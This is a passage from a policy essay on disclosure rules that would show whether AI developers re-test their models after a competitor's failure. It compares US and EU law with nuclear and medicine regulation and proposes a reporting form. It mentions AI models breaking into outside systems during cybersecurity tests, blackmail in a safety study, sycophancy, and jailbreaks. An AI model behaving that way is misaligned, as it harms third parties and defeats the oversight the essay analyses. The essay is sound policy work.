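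California may soon change its rules. On November 18, 2026, the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is law but not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the act close to SB 53, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have been reportable in New York either.

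New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period can begin once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The shorter deadline doesn't require developers to search their logs. Fines for large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), will let an office in the state's Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would facilitate safety and transparency. The office could write a rule requiring developers to report or publish their re-tests without a new law. According to DWT, SB 53 gives California's agency no such broad authority to make rules.

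Otherwise, outsiders will see about as much as they do in California. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from disclosure, and the first annual report with aggregated information is due in 2028. Developers will need the office's agreement to submit the summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California they only have to inform the state.

New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register and must do so by January 1. The federal government could still try to block both states' laws, because President Trump's executive order directs agencies to challenge state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

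### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, which include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. They must also report serious incidents involving their own models. A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes closest in current law to a duty to re-test after a competitor's failure.

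Before releasing a model, a developer that has signed the Code prepares a Model Report for the EU's AI Office explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents or near misses "involving the model or a similar model".

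The Code defines a similar model as one that the developer assumes, based on public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and means of acting. This definition isn't limited to the developer's own models, so a competitor's incident can be a reason to reassess a model that customers are already using. A near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, is enough.

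If a competitor's incident does undermine the justification, the developer has to take these steps:

1. It repeats the full risk assessment, including tests of the model, though it can reuse any earlier work that is still appropriate.
2. It decides whether the risks are still acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model.
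3. It updates the Model Report and adds a changelog describing "how and why" the report has changed.
4. It gives the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally.

The changelog has to include a reason, so it could record what triggered a new assessment of a model. Neither California nor New York requires developers to state this. A regulator reading the changelog might learn that a developer re-tested a model, why it did so and what it found.

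However, the developer makes most of the judgements that lead to an update, including whether the competitor's model is similar to its own and whether the incident undermines its earlier reasoning. The Code also allows a "reasonable amount of time" for the update, without setting a deadline. If a developer runs a quick re-test the day after a competitor's incident and gets a clean result, it can argue that it has no grounds to think its justification has been undermined, and leave the Model Report as it was. The AI Office is therefore more likely to learn of a bad result than a clean one through the update duty.

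The AI Office has two other ways to learn of a clean result. Developers must normally update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, and include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. There are exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. The AI Office can also ask for a developer's records of its tests and of key decisions in its risk assessment. An official could use them to find out whether a company had considered the Hugging Face incident and, if it had decided to do nothing, why.

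The public gets much less information. A developer publishes a summary of a Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe the results and safeguards in general terms. The Code doesn't explicitly require the summary to include the changelog, so the public could see a revised summary without learning that a competitor's failure had prompted the revision.

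The Hugging Face break-in is a plausible trigger under these rules. The Code sets a five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and other leading models have similar hacking abilities. The spring 2026 training error is a harder case, because a grader reading a model's reasoning is not itself an incident. But the Code also lists as triggers developments suggesting that an earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, and a developer whose assessment relied on readable chains of thought might have had to reconsider it. OpenAI's sycophantic update and Anthropic's blackmail study both predate the Code.

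Developers don't have to sign the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did in 2025, while xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it hasn't promised to treat incidents in similar models as grounds for an update. The AI Office therefore probably has somewhat better records of re-tests for the signatories.

Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules and test models itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand any level of access to a model, up to what the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the Commission is testing. The Commission could therefore test every major developer's model for a failure found in a competitor's. The results would show which models had the fault but, as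 with Gray Swan's tests, not whether their developers had already looked for it.

Signatories to the Code must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed. They generally can't delay an evaluator from publishing its findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to test a model soon after a competitor's incident, without waiting for the developer to announce a test.

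### What developers' own safety frameworks promise

SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The developer must also explain how it revisits and updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update. The law doesn't specify those criteria, so a developer can comply without mentioning other companies' incidents.

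If a large developer promised in its framework to re-test its models after a competitor's serious incident, SB 53 would give that promise legal force. The law penalises large developers that fail to comply with their own frameworks by up to $1 million per violation, which encourages them to keep their promises but also gives them a reason to promise less.

Developers have mostly chosen triggers for re-testing that concern their own models. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed, which meant a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated improvements. A competitor's failure would not trigger an assessment under either criterion. Anthropic's later risk reports, which follow a calendar schedule, are more useful to outsiders.

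OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. The framework doesn't appear to commit OpenAI to re-testing its models after a competitor's model fails. Outsiders therefore have reason to expect an announcement if OpenAI relaxes its safeguards because of a competitor's release, but not if it runs a test because of a competitor's incident.

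The Code of Practice goes further, requiring signatories to describe when they will run quick additional tests throughout a model's life. Its examples are internal to the developer, such as elapsed time or computing power used in training, but the list is not exhaustive. Signatories must also review their whole framework if an incident in a similar model is likely to indicate that one of their own models poses an unacceptable risk.

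A competitor's failure might show up more clearly in public records if it led a developer to change its framework. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. The developer could cite the competitor's failure there, though Zhu's study of earlier framework revisions suggests that developers can't be relied on to describe their changes fully. The requirement doesn't apply to a re-test that leaves the framework unchanged.

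### Questions put directly to companies

A regulator can also ask a company what it tested, which avoids narrow legal definitions. The answer will reveal a re-test only if the question covers it, and the public may never see the answer.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC issued the orders for a study of the industry and didn't accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. It was mainly concerned about children and teenagers. Among other things, it asked how the companies measure, test and monitor for harm before and after release.

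The FTC's interest in testing after release is valuable because system cards reveal little about such testing. A company that re-tested its chatbot for sycophancy after OpenAI's rollback might have had to describe that test if it concerned harm to users. But the FTC's announcement of the orders didn't mention asking what prompts a test, and Anthropic didn't receive an order.

Wilfully making a false statement in a report that the FTC requires is a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both. The risk of prison makes these answers more credible than a press statement. The answers do not appear to be public, and a summary could take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. That report described the companies' practices largely in aggregate.

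In December 2025, 42 attorneys general from US states and territories sent a letter about sycophancy to 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They wanted the companies to test their models for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release, and to let independent auditors publish their findings without the company's approval. They asked for commitments by January 16, 2026.

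In this letter, the attorneys general came closer than the FTC did in its orders to asking companies to re-test after a competitor's model fails, because they treated harm linked to some companies' chatbots as a reason for all 13 to test. But the letter was mostly about future models, and it set no direct penalty for ignoring it or replying falsely. A false reply might still break a state's consumer protection law. The companies' replies do not appear to be public. If a recipient added a sycophancy test to its next system card, either the letter or OpenAI's rollback could be the reason.

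The European Commission's requests of August 2026, which followed that summer's break-ins, reached the most companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia were asked about their safety and security measures and how they train their models. A Commission spokesman said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*.

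With so many recipients, the Commission has very likely questioned some developers that reporters aren't known to have asked about Irregular's tests. But it didn't name the companies, and its spokesman gave no details of its discussions with them about the incidents. It isn't known whether the Commission asked the companies if they had searched their own logs or re-tested their models.

Under the AI Act, a company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $50 billion, 3% is $1.5 billion, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. AFP describes the requests as a use of the Commission's new powers, which suggests that these fines apply. The Commission must protect business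 secrets if it later opens proceedings, so even an investigation might not make the answers public.

In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A request for documents can reveal more than a questionnaire because it may reach emails in which staff discussed whether to check their own model for a fault found in a competitor's. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison. The FTC normally keeps such material confidential during an investigation, so the public would most likely learn of it through a lawsuit or settlement.

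Legislators can also question developers. Daily Journal's *California lawmakers press OpenAI, Anthropic on AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported in August that state lawmakers were pressing both companies about their safeguards. If lawmakers ask such questions at a public hearing, the public hears the answers at the same time as the government.

### What regulators and the public can see

The table shows what each instrument could reveal, as of December 2026, about a check that a developer made because of a competitor's failure.

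| Instrument | Status | What regulators can see | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | In force | The same as the public | Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments for a new or substantially modified model, with no need to state a trigger |
| SB 53 incident report | In force | Only a check that uncovers a critical safety incident | No individual reports; anonymised information from 2027 at most |
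| SB 53 internal-use summary | In force | A check that is part of a catastrophic risk assessment, even if clean | Nothing |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as under SB 53, plus anything the state adds by rule | Much the same as under SB 53, plus anything the state adds by rule |
| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories | A new assessment and the reason for it, if the developer updates its Model Report; other records on request | A summary at most, possibly without the reason |
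| Developers' own frameworks | Required by SB 53 | Whether the developer kept its promises, if the state investigates | The promises, and the justification for any material change |
| FTC orders, September 2025 | Sent to seven companies | How they test companion chatbots before and after release | No answers so far, as far as is known |
| Attorneys general's letter, December 2025 | A request with no legal force | Whatever the companies chose to tell them | The letter, but apparently no replies |
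| European Commission requests, August 2026 | Sent to more than 30 companies | Answers about safety, security and training | The general topics only |
| FTC demands, 2026 | Investigation under way | Documents about safety incidents and safeguards | Nothing yet, unless the FTC brings a case or the companies publish their answers |

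## Disclosure rules that would make these checks visible

No current law requires AI developers to say publicly whether they checked their own models after a competitor's model failed. Regulators in nuclear power and medicine already ask companies this kind of question, and software security has a voluntary version of the practice. Two AI developers have also given access to outside evaluators, who could tell the public whether the developers ran such checks.

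### A duty to answer and a duty to publish

A rule can require developers to publish what they find, or to say whether they re-tested their models after a competitor's model failed. A developer that never re-tests has nothing to publish, so it complies fully with the first kind of rule. The second kind requires an answer from every developer that is asked, though a developer can lawfully answer that it did not re-test.

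In the earlier example, the developer had a 40% chance of having made no check, a 40% chance of having checked and found no fault, and a 20% chance of having checked and found one. If it must disclose whether it checked, a "no" tells readers that it didn't. If it answers "yes", the chance that it found a fault rises from 20% to one in three (0.20 out of 0.60).

Suppose the developer answers "yes" but won't give the result. If half of all developers with clean results publish them and none with faults do, the chance that this one found the fault rises to 50% (0.20 out of 0.40). Once a company has admitted running the test, readers know it has a result to report. Requiring an answer would therefore lead some companies to publish results that no rule requires, though how many would depend on how sceptical readers are.

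Disclosure rules also have to require developers to report what they checked and how, because a developer that tries ten prompts in an afternoon can truthfully say that it checked.

### Vendor lists in software security

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University publishes notes about security flaws that affect several companies' products. Each note lists the companies and marks each one as affected, not affected or unknown. It also gives the date CERT/CC notified each company, and the company's statement if it made one.

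CERT/CC has used this format for AI developers in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, published on April 25, 2025. It reports statuses for two jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.

| Company | Notified | First issue | Second issue | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | March 6 | Not affected | Unknown | Yes, dated March 27 |
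| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | March 6 | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| Meta | March 18 | Unknown | Unknown | None received |
| X | April 8 | Unknown | Unknown | None received |

This list shows when each company was told about the problem and that it had made no statement to CERT/CC by a particular date. Most of the earlier cases lacked these two facts. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had 50 days to reply before publication. Readers can see this without searching the companies' websites, and they know the companies were asked.

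The statuses are much less informative, because "Unknown" could describe a company that never looked, one that was still looking, or one that fixed the problem and told nobody. The last is a real possibility, because CERT/CC also wrote that various affected vendors had provided statements and changed their services, although its list contains only one statement. CERT/CC's text includes Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services, but its list has no entry for Microsoft.

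The status "Not affected" is misleading here too. The text names DeepSeek among the services affected by both jailbreaks. In its statement, DeepSeek classified the report as a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. It did not deny that the first jailbreak worked. A reader who saw only the status would probably conclude that DeepSeek had tested its model and found nothing.

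CERT/CC says in a disclaimer attached to the data that its notes mainly identify companies, not specific products, so a status may not show which model a company tested. It also says it supports only "known affected" and "known not affected", so there is no label for a company that didn't reply. A list designed for re-tests would need labels for "not checked", "still checking" and "no reply". It would also need a way to make companies answer, since only one of the seven did.

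### Nuclear bulletins and the Davis-Besse case

When one nuclear plant develops a fault that others may share, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can send a bulletin to every operator of a similar plant and require a written reply under oath or affirmation.

On March 7, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in leaking coolant had corroded more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the reactor's pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), from the audit office of the US Congress, called this the most serious safety issue in the country's commercial nuclear industry since the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

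Eleven days after the discovery, the NRC (2002) sent a bulletin to the operators of all pressurised-water reactors, the type used at Davis-Besse. Each operator had to meet a series of deadlines:

- Within 7 days, it had to tell the NRC if it couldn't provide the information on time, and propose an alternative.
- Within 15 days, it had to describe its past inspections of the lid, assess whether they could detect damage like Davis-Besse's, and report any deposits or corrosion it had found.
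- Within 60 days, it had to justify its programme for finding boric acid leaks in the rest of the system that contains the coolant.
- Within 30 days of restarting the reactor after its next inspection of the lid, it had to report what it had inspected, found and repaired.

In its bulletin, the NRC also asked each operator when it had last inspected the lid's entire bare surface, and added, "If no 100 percent bare metal inspection has ever been conducted, indicate so". An AI regulator could use almost the same sentence to make developers write "not checked" if they had not re-tested their models.

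Operators of 68 of the country's 69 pressurised-water reactors answered the 15-day questions. The exception, Davis-Besse, promised to reply once it had established the cause. The NRC reviewed the answers and identified no other plant with similar conditions. It had no concerns about 49 plants and sorted the other 19 by how urgently it wanted more information from them. The NRC tracked the replies on a public page, *Bulletin 2002-01 Plant Specific Information*. Outsiders could therefore learn about plants with nothing wrong, whereas AI developers have little reason to publish the equivalent clean results.

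The NRC estimated that each reply would take an average of 135 hours, or a little over three weeks of one person's working time.

These replies were less reassuring than they first appeared. In a draft of a later bulletin, the NRC (2003) explained that it had to ask operators for more detail, and then learned that most of them inspected the vulnerable metal parts only as far as the industry's engineering code required. Many examined the bottom of the reactor vessel without removing the insulation, so they could truthfully report finding no leaks even though they might have missed a small one. When a plant in Texas found such a leak in April 2003, NRC staff concluded that inspections at many other plants would probably have missed it.

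FirstEnergy, the operator of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, gave the NRC false answers to an earlier bulletin. The NRC sent that bulletin in August 2001, after cracks turned up in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid at the Oconee plant. It required operators to inspect their own nozzles by the end of the year or justify waiting. FirstEnergy sent five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough for it to wait. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC. The NRC (2006) had separately fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, the largest fine in the agency's history.

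The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* found that staff had questioned FirstEnergy's letters but had not independently reviewed the results of the company's past inspections. Doing so might have shown them in autumn 2001 that the reactor was leaking. GAO found that the NRC had considered FirstEnergy a good performer and had therefore inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a developer that has a reputation for openness.

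The 2001 bulletin still did some good. FirstEnergy delayed the inspection that the bulletin called for, but found the cavity during it. By the end of November 2001, operators had found cracks in the nozzles of every other reactor built to the same manufacturer's design. Some of those discoveries, including Oconee's, came before the bulletin, so it didn't prompt all of them.

### The nitrosamine review of medicines

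In June 2018, a manufacturer told European regulators that it had found NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, in the blood pressure medicine valsartan. NDMA belongs to a family of chemicals called nitrosamines. The European Medicines Agency's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) describes how the regulators widened their review in September 2018 to four related medicines, because their manufacture involved the same reaction. A year later, they asked the makers of all chemically synthesised medicines to check their products, and in 2020 they extended the request to biological medicines.

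The companies had to work through three steps:

1. Evaluate whether the product could contain nitrosamines, given its ingredients and how it is made.
2. If there is a risk, test the product.
3. If the test confirms a problem, change the product or its manufacture.

Companies must report the outcome of the first step even if they find no risk, according to *Information on nitrosamines for marketing authorisation holders*, which HMA published on behalf of Europe's national regulators. They can report several products with the same outcome in one email. The first step was due by March 31, 2021 for chemical medicines and July 1, 2021 for biological ones, according to *EMA addresses risk evaluation, mitigation for nitrosamines* (Oakes, 2020).

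This design keeps costs down because every company does the paperwork but only those with a plausible risk do the laboratory work. It would suit the training error of spring 2026, in which graders could read models' reasoning. Each developer would first report whether any of its graders could receive the reasoning. Developers that couldn't rule this out would inspect samples of their graders' inputs, and only those that found the error would have to correct it and report the changes.

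Companies also have to revisit their evaluation when new information appears. The early reviews concentrated on small nitrosamines, such as NDMA, that form mainly while the active ingredient is being made. Since 2020, regulators have received more and more reports of nitrosamines that form from the active ingredient itself. By one estimate cited by the European Medicines Agency, about 40% of marketed products may be at risk. A company that reported no risk in 2021 could have missed these nitrosamines even if it was right about the ones it knew of. An AI developer's clean result has the same limit, because it covers a fault only as people understood it at the time of the test.

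The review has also been slow. Companies had trouble developing sensitive enough tests, and regulators extended the deadlines for the final step into the second half of 2023, five years after the first discovery. The public learned less from the review than from the nuclear bulletins. The European Medicines Agency calls compliance with the first step high but gives no percentage, and it reports only that "a proportion" of chemical medicines turned out to be at risk.

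The United States uses a similar three-step process but, according to the trade article *Nitrosamine Drug Substance-related Impurities*, companies don't have to submit their risk assessments to the Food and Drug Administration. A European regulator can conclude that a company is late if it hasn't received an assessment, but the American agency has to ask the company first.

### Evaluators inside the company

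All three systems begin with a company's own answers, and Davis-Besse shows the danger of accepting them unchecked. An outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, known as an embedded evaluator, could check a developer's answers against its internal records.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. METR can publish its reports without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information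 and request delays.

In a November 5 report, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The fact that a developer ran a re-test, the date, and the competitor's failure that prompted the test are much less sensitive, so an access agreement could exempt them from redaction and delay.

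If a developer's agreement with an evaluator doesn't cover checks prompted by competitors' failures, the evaluator may never look at them. These agreements are also voluntary, so the developers that disclose least are unlikely to have an evaluator who could supply the missing information.

The regular reports on model behaviour that Anthropic promised in September could also help if they include every check that follows a competitor's failure, because readers would then see clean results as well as faults. If Anthropic instead chooses what to include by how serious a finding is, most clean results will probably remain private.

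### A short record for every check

A workable rule could combine parts of these systems. A regulator would name a failure and send the same form to every large developer, as the NRC does. Each developer would have 15 days to reply and could answer "not checked". It would have to update its reply if it later ran a check or learned something new. The regulator would publish the replies in one list, as CERT/CC does, and evaluators with access would verify a sample.

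The form needs only nine entries. The table shows how Anthropic could have filled it in for its search of stored transcripts, first when it published its July report and then after its September corrections.

| Entry | July 30, 2026 | September 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in, July 21 | Unchanged |
| Date learned | By July 23 | Unchanged |
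| Models covered | Claude models in cybersecurity tests; the incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Also an early version of Opus 4.6, which was involved in the fourth incident |
| Method | Search by an AI agent | Scan for signs of internet access, then review by Claude |
| Number of runs or transcripts | 141,006 runs | About 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million |
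| Result | Three incidents, in six runs | Four incidents, in seven runs; no others of similar or worse severity |
| Known gaps | The search had missed some transcripts, but Anthropic didn't know this yet | The fourth incident still needs a full analysis; the scan may not cover every test unrelated to hacking |
| Changes made | Stopped all cybersecurity tests on July 23 | Added pre-release tests and monitoring; hardened test environments; set requirements for outside partners |
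| Outside confirmation | None; in talks with METR | None; agreement signed with METR |

Anthropic published nearly all of this anyway, spread across several long posts. The form would put it in one place, so readers could compare it with other developers' replies, and keeping both versions would show what changed. The July version also shows that a developer can list only the gaps it knows about, which limits any such form.

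The form is most useful for developers that currently publish nothing. Suppose two developers, B and C, receive it after the same break-in. B has not run a check, while C ran one and found no problem.

| Entry | B: not checked | C: checked and clean |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | OpenAI's disclosure, July 21 | OpenAI's disclosure, July 21 |
| Date learned | July 21 | July 22 |
| Models covered | None | Both models on sale, by exact version, and one unreleased model |
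| Method | None; B believes its test machines have no internet connection | Search of stored transcripts; simulated break-in |
| Number of runs or transcripts | 0 | 60,000 transcripts; 300 simulated runs per model |
| Result | Not checked | No unauthorised access; no attacks in the simulation |
| Known gaps | B last confirmed in March that the machines were offline | C doesn't have its contractor's logs; the simulation could miss an attack rate below 1% |
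| Changes made | None | None |
| Outside confirmation | None | An evaluator reviewed 500 of the transcripts |

Today, both companies would probably look the same to outsiders, because neither would have published anything. With the replies published, readers can see that B's reason for not checking depends on a fact B last confirmed in March. That reason may still be a good one, and the reply doesn't show that B's models have the fault. C's reply includes enough detail for readers to judge how strong its clean result is. The 1% figure follows from C's 300 runs, just as a true rate of about 3% was still possible after zero blackmail in 100 runs.

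The form would also have changed what the public knew about Google. If a regulator had sent it on July 21, the reply would have been due on August 5. By Irregular's account, Google already knew of Gemini's break-ins, so it would have had to report them or give an incomplete answer. The Wall Street Journal published the story about six weeks after that deadline.

### Would developers stop testing?

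Some economists argue that a duty to publish test results can discourage testing. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) compare firms that must disclose what they learn about their products' dangers with firms that may keep it private. If firms know the same amount under either rule, consumers benefit from mandatory disclosure. But firms investigate more when they can withhold bad news, and this can make voluntary disclosure better for society overall.

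*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes a related problem. If a seller is free to hide test results, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested the product and got bad news, so the seller may as well test it and publish. If the law requires the seller to reveal any test results, buyers can believe that a silent seller hasn't tested the product, so the seller has less reason to test it.

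Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandatory disclosure by sellers. He agrees that it makes them investigate less, but argues that sellers who can hide bad news tend to spend too much on gathering information. This argument for mandatory disclosure is weaker for AI safety tests, where the greater worry is too little testing.

An invented example shows how the objection works and what a duty to answer changes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in three chance that its model has the same fault as a competitor's. A test costs $0.5 million. Publishing a clean result is worth $3 million in reputation, and publishing a fault costs $9 million.

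| Rule | Expected value of testing | Value of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may hide a bad result | +$1.5 million | 0 |
| It must publish any result | −$1.5 million | 0 |
| It must publish any result, and must also state publicly if it did not test, which costs $2 million | −$1.5 million | −$2 million |

Under the first rule, the developer tests. It has a two-thirds chance of a clean result worth $3 million, an expected gain of $2 million, and it loses nothing if it hides a fault. Under the second, it also has a one-third chance of losing $9 million by publishing a fault. That expected loss of $3 million exceeds the expected gain, so it doesn't test. Under the third, testing costs the developer less than not testing.

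The reply to the economists therefore depends on a developer losing enough by admitting that it has not checked. If the admission cost only $1 million, the developer would still prefer not to test. In Matthews and Postlewaite's model, a duty to answer would add nothing because buyers already know what silence means, but readers of AI developers' records don't. A named company's written "no" to a question about a famous failure is also harder to explain to customers than silence.

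A regulator could also give developers time to fix a fault before publishing it. If this cut the cost of publication from $9 million to $4 million, testing would be worth about $0.2 million even without a penalty for saying "no". The example leaves out the most obvious benefit of testing, which is that the developer can fix a fault before it hurts anyone.

If answering "no" has serious consequences, companies have a reason to lie. FirstEnergy would have had to shut down its reactor to do the inspection, and the Department of Justice set the company's financial penalty to reflect the revenue it had gained by delaying. An AI developer can usually re-test a model without taking its product off the market, so it has less to gain from a false "yes". It has a stronger reason to lie if it has already found a fault that would force it to withdraw a model.

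### Attackers and paperwork

Published replies could help attackers by showing which models have an unfixed fault. The form limits this risk because developers use it to report the kind of method and the number of runs, not the prompts or code that produced the failure. If a developer has found a fault but not yet fixed it, it could send the full reply to the regulator at once, and the regulator could publish it after a fixed delay. CERT/CC gave most of the companies on its AI list 50 days' notice, which seems a reasonable starting point.

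Reporting "not checked" might also attract attackers, who could guess that the developer has no defence. But once a competitor's failure is public, attackers can try to reproduce it on every model, without a list of which ones were checked. Outsiders would have little to attack when the fault is in training or internal testing, such as graders that could read a model's reasoning. Details of a failure also help defenders, as those from OpenAI helped Anthropic build its simulated break-in.

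The nuclear record gives more support to the complaint that replies would become a formality. In 1997, the NRC sent operators a letter asking about nozzle cracks. It closed Davis-Besse's case in 1999 with a reply that, according to the task force, closely followed a form letter and discussed no plant-specific information in any detail. Nobody inspected the plant to see whether it had done what it promised. AI companies could just as easily submit the same paragraph about rigorous testing every time.

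Asking for numbers makes this harder, since a developer has to state how many runs it made and on which model version. Someone also has to verify the answers. The task force recommended follow-up checks on operators' responses to important bulletins, and checking a sample of replies would be enough to deter most false ones. If evaluators audited a random 10% of replies, a developer that filed 12 false ones in a year would have a 72% chance of having at least one of them audited (1 − 0.9¹²). Evaluators who could do these audits already have some of the necessary access at Anthropic and OpenAI.

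Even an unaudited reply has some value, because it puts a specific claim on record under the company's name. The NRC did not catch FirstEnergy's false letters in 2001, but prosecutors could later use them as evidence. Their case would have been much weaker if the company had said nothing.

### Who decides which failures count

AI models fail in public every week, and developers can't formally respond to every failure, so someone has to choose which ones require a response. The EU's Code of Practice leaves most of that choice to the developer, which has an interest in deciding that a competitor's problem is irrelevant. A fixed legal definition would be more predictable but might not cover the next kind of failure, just as California's definition didn't cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

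A regulator that names each trigger avoids both problems and can act quickly. The NRC acted within 11 days of the discovery at Davis-Besse. The regulator could ask whether there is good evidence of the failure, whether other developers' models or methods could plausibly share the cause, and how much harm the fault could do. It could also start with the companies most likely to be affected, as European regulators did with medicines made by the same reaction.

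On those criteria, the Hugging Face break-in would be an easy choice. The faulty tests at Irregular would justify sending a form to each of its clients, which would also have revealed how many it had. The training error that Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 had caused no known harm, but it was so easy to check for that a regulator could reasonably ask about it. Sycophancy would qualify if the regulator's remit included harm to individual users. The blackmail scenarios are a harder case because they were so contrived, and a regulator might decide that public tests already provide enough information.

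If a regulator named 12 triggers a year and each reply took as long as the NRC's estimate, a developer would spend 1,620 hours a year on replies, less than one full-time job. The tests would cost extra, but only for developers that chose to run them.

Regulators can also choose triggers badly. Operators first found this type of nozzle cracking in 1991 at Bugey, a French plant. The task force found that the NRC and the American industry had treated some of the foreign evidence as not applicable to US plants, and that NRC staff didn't fully appreciate how seriously the French regulator took the risk of corrosion. By 2002, such corrosion had eaten through the lid at Davis-Besse. To guard against this, a regulator could let researchers, companies and the public propose triggers, and publish its reasons for rejecting any.

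New York's new AI office could try this first, using its power to add reporting requirements.
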